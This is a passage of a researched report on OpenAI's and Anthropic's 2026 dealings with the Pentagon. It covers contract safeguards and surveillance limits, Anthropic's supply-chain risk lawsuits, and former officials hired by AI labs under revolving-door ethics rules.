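OpenAI keeps control of the safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", a category that can include drones and aircraft. It can run and update classifiers, which are programs that check how the model is being used. Its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers take part in the work. If the government breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract. As written, these terms give OpenAI more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude on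 Pentagon systems.

The amendment, made on March 2 after a weekend of criticism, prohibited the intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement. The deal therefore excluded the NSA, Nakasone's former agency, but its terms did not exclude US Cyber Command, which he had also led and which already had a contract with OpenAI.

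### Whether the limits bind

The first version was open to an objection about purchased data. Government agencies may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers, and an AI model could assemble it into detailed profiles. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that this could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. The amendment partly addresses his objection by naming purchased data, but it still prohibits only intentional or deliberate surveillance.

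That qualification also matters for a criticism by Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt. He pointed to Executive Order 12333, which the contract cites as a limit. The order lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad, which can include Americans' messages. A rule against deliberately monitoring Americans does not clearly cover searches of data collected while monitoring foreigners.

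Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on social media that Mulligan had told him the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of federal law that governs most activities of the CIA and the NSA. Jain agreed that this would narrow the uses but told Nolan that it "doesn't solve the problem". Military operations fall under Title 10, and legal scholars say the two kinds of work increasingly overlap. The Defense Intelligence Agency does both, so its analysts could examine purchased data under Title 10. The amendment's exclusion of intelligence agencies therefore gives more protection than Mulligan's first answer did, unless the Pentagon signs the further agreement that the amendment allows.

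Jain also objected that the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published language supports this only weakly. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but the clause on autonomous weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" and does not specify which version of the policy counts. The unpublished parts of the contract may have firmer wording.

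The technical safeguards are the better argument for OpenAI, because a classifier can block a request even when the contract arguably permits it. But the safeguards protect the public only as long as OpenAI wants them to, and outsiders cannot inspect them on a classified network. Amodei called them "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information obtained. He was a rival who had just lost the business, but he also knew the Pentagon's negotiating position better than most critics.

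### Employees and Kalinowski's resignation

Many OpenAI employees were not persuaded at first. Current and former staff criticized the agreement on social media, and Altman, Mulligan and the safety researcher Boaz Barak tried to calm employees by explaining it in more detail, The Information reported.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned in March over the deal. She wrote in a public post that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization had deserved more deliberation than they got. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but faulted OpenAI's governance, because she thought the company had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails. The amendment supports her complaint somewhat, since OpenAI had to add language on surveillance three days after announcing the deal.

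### “Appropriate human judgment”

Baker discussed human control again in April, at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. She said that analysts, service members and diplomats would need training to keep applying what the Pentagon calls "appropriate human judgment". Nextgov reported that she also said no large language model was foolproof and that AI could change everything from paperwork to "the targeting cycle", the process of finding, choosing and striking targets.

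The phrase comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that OpenAI's contract cites. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive therefore regulates such weapons without prohibiting them, and a contract that requires human control only where Pentagon policy does may not require it for all of them.

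Baker knows this policy from her time at the Pentagon. She was the second-ranking official in the policy office, which was responsible for the directive, when the department reissued it in January 2023, though this does not show that she helped write it. Her emphasis on training is sensible because people who use a tool that suggests targets may learn to approve whatever it suggests. OpenAI's refusal to install models on drones does not address that problem, since a model in the cloud can still help choose a target.

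### Sacks and the Biden officials

David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, attacked Anthropic for employing former Biden officials, a group that includes Chhabra, and treated the hiring as evidence of the company's politics. In his order of February 27, Trump also called Anthropic a "radical left" company.

The hiring does not easily explain the outcome, however. OpenAI has hired more Biden veterans than Anthropic, and two of them, Baker and Mulligan, appeared before its staff on the day it got the agreement. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's leaders in their announcements, but neither mentioned the former Biden officials on its staff. In an internal memo, Amodei blamed the company's failure to support Trump, its support for AI regulation and its insistence on the two limits. Chhabra's background may have made Anthropic easier to attack, but there is no sign that dismissing him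 would have satisfied Hegseth, who wanted a contract term.

### The lawsuits and the former officials who took part

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. The older one, Section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Anthropic challenged its use in a California court. Challenges under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

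The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former senior national security officials, and from Leon Panetta, who ran both the CIA and the Pentagon under Obama. OpenAI and Google employees also filed one in their personal capacities. The docket doesn't name the members of the first two groups, so it doesn't show whether anyone on Anthropic's council signed. The only outside brief listed for the Pentagon is from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

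Anthropic did better in California, where Lin provisionally blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26. The government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit a week later, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. On August 27, Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She pointed out that agencies were still discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company, and that the NSA had reportedly begun using it.

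The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 law.

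The result depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that manipulation requires no bad motive and depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic said it had no switch that could turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

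Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation. The warning applies fairly strongly to OpenAI, which kept the right to update its safeguards while the Pentagon uses its models. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed in support of Anthropic, thought the ruling left contractors uncertain about which terms they could safely enforce.

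The two decisions can stand together because the laws define the risk differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The Pentagon needs only one valid designation. It can continue removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported on the day of the ruling in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

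On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings favorable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had appeared by early December, and the designation remained in force.

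## Later hires, counterintelligence staff and conflict-of-interest rules, 2026

Anthropic kept hiring former officials while the supply-chain risk designation was in force. James Baker joined the company as "strategist-in-residence" in May 2026, partway through federal agencies' six-month withdrawal from Claude. From 2015 to 2025, he led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies how technology, economics and social change will affect warfare over the long term. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic*, Baker leads analysis of how AI is changing American institutions and the competition with China.

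James Baker told Defense One that at Anthropic he wanted to work on whether present institutions could survive AI systems that improve themselves. His job there has little to do with sales. He had advised defense secretaries on long-term problems, and his office predicted in a 2016 study that robotics and AI would make war cheaper and reduce the advantage of expensive weapons such as $90 million jets. The Pentagon closed the office in March 2025 and reopened a smaller version that October, so his old post gives Anthropic little access to current decisions.

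The next two recruits came from White House offices. Sihao Huang joined Anthropic in September to lead its strategy on frontier compute, the chips and data centers needed to train the largest models. He had led the AI team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he coordinated work on national security, science policy and semiconductors. Around the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that Thomas Lind had joined its National Security Policy team to work on cybersecurity and strategic risks. He had handled AI policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber defense. Both moves appear in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

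The labs also hired from President Trump's White House for more general jobs. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February, and Dean Ball, a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, started at OpenAI in July. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, which the Anthropic trustee Fontaine runs, told the agency that the labs knew the administration could hurt them through procurement, export controls and supply-chain designations, and had learned from Anthropic's experience that good relations with the White House are worth having. Her explanation fits the autumn hires better than Liddell's appointment, which came in the same month that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down.

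Ball soon became an example of the opposite effect. He predicted that the administration would discourage American companies from using Chinese models by creating regulatory risk around them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, responded on X by calling him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball had helped write the administration's AI policy less than two years earlier, but this did not protect him or OpenAI from a public insult. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny, though it did not report any action by the Pentagon.

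### Dan Driscoll

Driscoll had held a higher defense post than any of these recruits. As Army secretary he oversaw nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilians, and also served as acting head of the ATF, the federal agency that regulates firearms and explosives. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that he is a former Army officer and was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance. He left the Pentagon in September after 18 months and repeated clashes with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of the military's modernization. OpenAI announced his appointment on November 2.

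OpenAI created the post, senior counselor for national security modernization, for Driscoll. It said he would focus mainly on helping American allies use AI responsibly, and would work with governments, industry and universities to support "the buildout of democratic AI". The company connected the appointment to Daybreak, its cyber defense program, which it has opened to Ukraine. Driscoll knows Ukrainian officials well because he helped broker talks on ending the country's war with Russia.

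Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, saw a more commercial purpose. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI was hiring significant officials to strengthen its relationship and business with government agencies. This is compatible with the earlier description of the role, since allied governments are customers too, and someone who explains to OpenAI's teams what armies need also helps them make products armies will buy. Lee also thought the new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

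Driscoll's record in office gives Lee's concern some substance. As secretary, he pushed the Pentagon to buy commercial software instead of having it custom-built. OpenAI, which sells commercial software and stood to gain from that policy, hired him two months after he left. There is no evidence that he had a future employer in mind, and many people who never went to work for a software company have recommended the same change.

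His quarrel with Hegseth also makes him a less useful contact. If OpenAI had mainly wanted someone to win favors from the Pentagon's current leaders, it could have found a better candidate.

### What Driscoll may do for OpenAI

Two laws impose cooling-off periods on Driscoll. The first, section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, covers the whole executive branch. For one year, a former "senior" official may not contact his old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. "Very senior" officials, such as cabinet secretaries, must wait two years, and their ban extends to top officials in every agency. The Army secretary is paid one level below the cabinet and counts as senior, so Driscoll's ban lasts until September 2027. It covers the entire Pentagon because officials at his level cannot use the exception that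 lets many former officials treat each military service as a separate agency.

The second law, section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018, applies only to people who leave the Pentagon, so it does not cover Huang's or Lind's work at the White House. It bans lobbying for one or two years, depending on rank. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 1000.32* (2020), which implements the law, sets the ban at two years for three- and four-star officers and "very senior civilian equivalents". Driscoll is almost certainly one of those civilians, since he was the superior of the Army's four-star generals.

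| Rule | Lasts for Driscoll until | What he may not do | What he may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207, particular contracts or cases he worked on himself | No end date | Represent OpenAI to the government on that contract or case | Advise OpenAI internally |
| Section 207, particular contracts or cases under his responsibility in his last year | September 2028 | The same | The same |
| Section 207, cooling-off period | September 2027 | Contact the Pentagon for OpenAI to seek official action | Advise internally; contact other agencies |
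| Section 207, foreign governments | September 2027 | Help a foreign government influence American officials | Help OpenAI sell to foreign governments |
| Section 1045 | September 2028 | Lobby senior Pentagon officials; lobby senior officials elsewhere on Pentagon matters, or help others do so | Help colleagues prepare to lobby the Pentagon |

The Pentagon interpreted Section 1045 more narrowly than the law firm Wiley Rein had in *2018 NDAA Imposes Sweeping New Revolving Door Restrictions on Lobbying Activities* (2018). Wiley Rein read the law as covering behind-the-scenes research, advice and strategy as well as direct contacts. Under the Pentagon's later instruction, the ban on such preparatory work applies only when the target of the lobbying is outside the Pentagon.

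Under these rules, Driscoll may draft OpenAI's pitch for an Army program if someone else delivers it, but he may not help colleagues prepare to lobby the White House about the same program. He also may not lobby Vance on Pentagon matters before September 2028, although he could talk to Vance about AI regulation in general.

Most of the work OpenAI described in its announcement is legal, because both laws mainly restrict contact with American officials. Driscoll can legally meet an allied defense ministry and recommend OpenAI's products. The rule on foreign governments is the most likely to affect him, and it covers private advice as well as public appearances. If Ukrainian officials asked him how to persuade the U.S. government to approve something, he could break the law by answering.

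The permanent ban covers only matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract with a named company. It does not cover general policies, so his support for commercial software does not permanently bar him from representing a company that sells it.

The rules are also difficult to enforce. Wiley Rein noted that section 1045 names no penalty for the official or the employer, whereas breaking section 207 is a crime. *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DOD Officials* (2022), a clause in the standard contracting rules, requires a bidder for a Pentagon contract to state, but only to the best of its knowledge, that the former officials who will work on the contract are obeying both laws. The standard rules did not govern OpenAI's two known Pentagon deals of 2025.

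Opinion on section 1045 divides roughly between people who worry about influence and people who worry about losing expertise. The watchdog group POGO welcomed it in *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain the Pentagon Swamp*, predicting that it would slow the flow of officials who become "influence-peddlers for the defense industry". Congress later ordered a study of the effects, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, carried out for the Pentagon. In *Effects of Certain Ethics Requirements on DOD Hiring, Retention, and Operations*, Levine, Barna and colleagues (2024) concluded that section 1045 was the most problematic of the four provisions they reviewed. A former official has to check four categories of prohibited subjects and nineteen exceptions before knowing whether a conversation is legal. The researchers thought the ban on behind-the-scenes work did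 little to prevent improper influence, because influence depends on contact with people still in office.

That reasoning is weaker for someone like Driscoll. His knowledge of the Army's plans and budget, and of how its leaders make decisions, could help a bid even if he never contacted the Army. Levine and colleagues accepted that misuse of inside information is a real concern, but considered a ban on advice too broad a remedy.

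### Protection against foreign spies

The labs have hired some people from the intelligence agencies to stop foreign governments from stealing the labs' technology or recruiting their staff. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security in August 2025. It has also hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. The Financial Times reported the CIA and "internal risk" hires in November 2026, as relayed by Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

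The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. It did not give the CIA recruits' names, number or former duties, so it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI hired experienced counterintelligence officers or people with other skills. Mahairas is easier to assess because his title is public and he had a long career at the FBI, which is responsible for catching foreign spies inside the United States.

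In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. Companies have an incentive to list risks thoroughly in such filings, since investors can sue over omissions, but Anthropic's report of specific attempts to get hired goes beyond a standard warning. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking Palantir employees.

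The companies have also restricted access to their offices. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and separates visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Meta's superintelligence lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that even senior vice presidents need permission to enter. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

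These jobs support OpenAI's security explanation for appointing Nakasone to its board. Hiring a retired FBI agent to run building security is poor evidence of a plan to sell software to the Pentagon. Counting him with Mulligan or Larson would overstate the move into defense work.

Former intelligence officers suit this work because they know from experience how foreign services approach a target, find out about debts or family abroad, and apply pressure. The same skills make the arrangement uncomfortable for staff, because monitoring that can identify an employee passing secrets to a foreign government can also identify one talking to a journalist or a regulator. Neither company has published rules to separate the two uses.

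### Whether the hires win contracts

Critics often use the number of former officials at AI companies to support claims about contracts. The largest count is Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 former senior Biden administration officials on August 3. By August 12, the group put the number at more than 100.

The tracker covers every agency and defines an AI company broadly enough to include chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms. An official who moved from the State Department to an investment fund can therefore appear in it. Its compilers used biographies and government records to identify people who might return to power under a future Democratic president, not to measure contracts.

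The Revolving Door Project says elsewhere that OpenAI's former defense officials "could also give them a leg up in defense contracting". This is plausible, but the group's own figures do not show that companies with more Biden officials get more military business. Palantir, which it describes as holding "mega contracts" with the Pentagon, had three such officials, far fewer than OpenAI. The officials at Meta all came from the State Department or the White House. This kind of count is therefore a poor guide to who wins contracts. Hiring former officials may still help, since Palantir has sold to the military for years and may employ many veterans of other administrations.

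Direct lobbying does not explain the results either. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million. It also paid outside firms, including the Trump-linked Ballard Partners, but still could not get the designation withdrawn.

Section 1045's cooling-off rule prohibited Nakasone from lobbying the Pentagon until early 2026, two years after he retired. While it was in force, OpenAI won contracts with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and later with Cyber Command. He could not legally have lobbied for either, but he could have advised the colleagues who did. The ban expired at about the time OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks, and there is no evidence that he took part in that negotiation.

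Levine and colleagues combined Pentagon data with LinkedIn profiles and lobbying records to see where former senior Pentagon officials go. They found that about 2% worked for the ten largest defense contractors and about a quarter for the hundred largest. Roughly a third worked for nonprofits, think tanks and universities, and about two-thirds for other employers, such as small consulting firms and companies new to defense. The shares add up to more than 100%, probably because some people have several jobs. Well under 1% were registered lobbyists for a top-hundred contractor.

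These figures are evidence against the idea that retired Pentagon leaders all go to work for the biggest arms makers. They are much weaker evidence about influence, because lobbying registration misses people who give advice without lobbying, and the researchers did not compare what companies won before and after hiring somebody. Any retired leaders who joined AI labs would be in the large group at other employers.

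A convincing test would compare similar companies that did and did not hire former officials over several years. It would also have to account for companies often hiring when they already expect to bid. OpenAI, for example, recruited Mulligan only after lifting its ban on military use. Five leading labs are too few to separate the effect of the hiring from other causes.

### The case for hiring people who know both sides

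Defenders of the practice can accept that former officials help companies sell. Many of the people Levine and colleagues interviewed said this was the purpose of hiring them. A company new to defense may not know whom to contact, what a requirement means, or how to adapt a product for soldiers. Former officials can help with these problems, and some interviewees thought that many such companies would never enter the market without them. The Pentagon would then have to choose from the same few large contractors.

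Many of the interviewees were former officials with jobs of this kind, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Their argument also fits small companies better than AI labs. OpenAI already had Microsoft as a reseller, and Google could afford to learn the procurement rules without help from a retired general. The labs are more likely to need translators for matters specific to military work, such as what a commander will do with an unreliable answer. James Baker and Driscoll can both help with that.

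The government also needs expertise from industry, and on this point the defenders have slightly better evidence. Levine and colleagues found no measurable sign that stricter rules made senior officers or civilians leave the Pentagon sooner. But their interviews suggested that the rules discouraged outside experts from accepting senior posts, because those experts expected to return to industry afterwards. If so, a longer ban on working for AI labs would make fewer AI specialists willing to spend a few years in government, at a time when the Pentagon has to judge systems that few of its staff understand.

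Nie Duncan thought that some officials left because they saw joining a lab before its stock market listing as a chance to take part in a historic event. Others, in Duncan's view, wanted to shape how AI is governed and believed they would have more influence in a lab than in the government.
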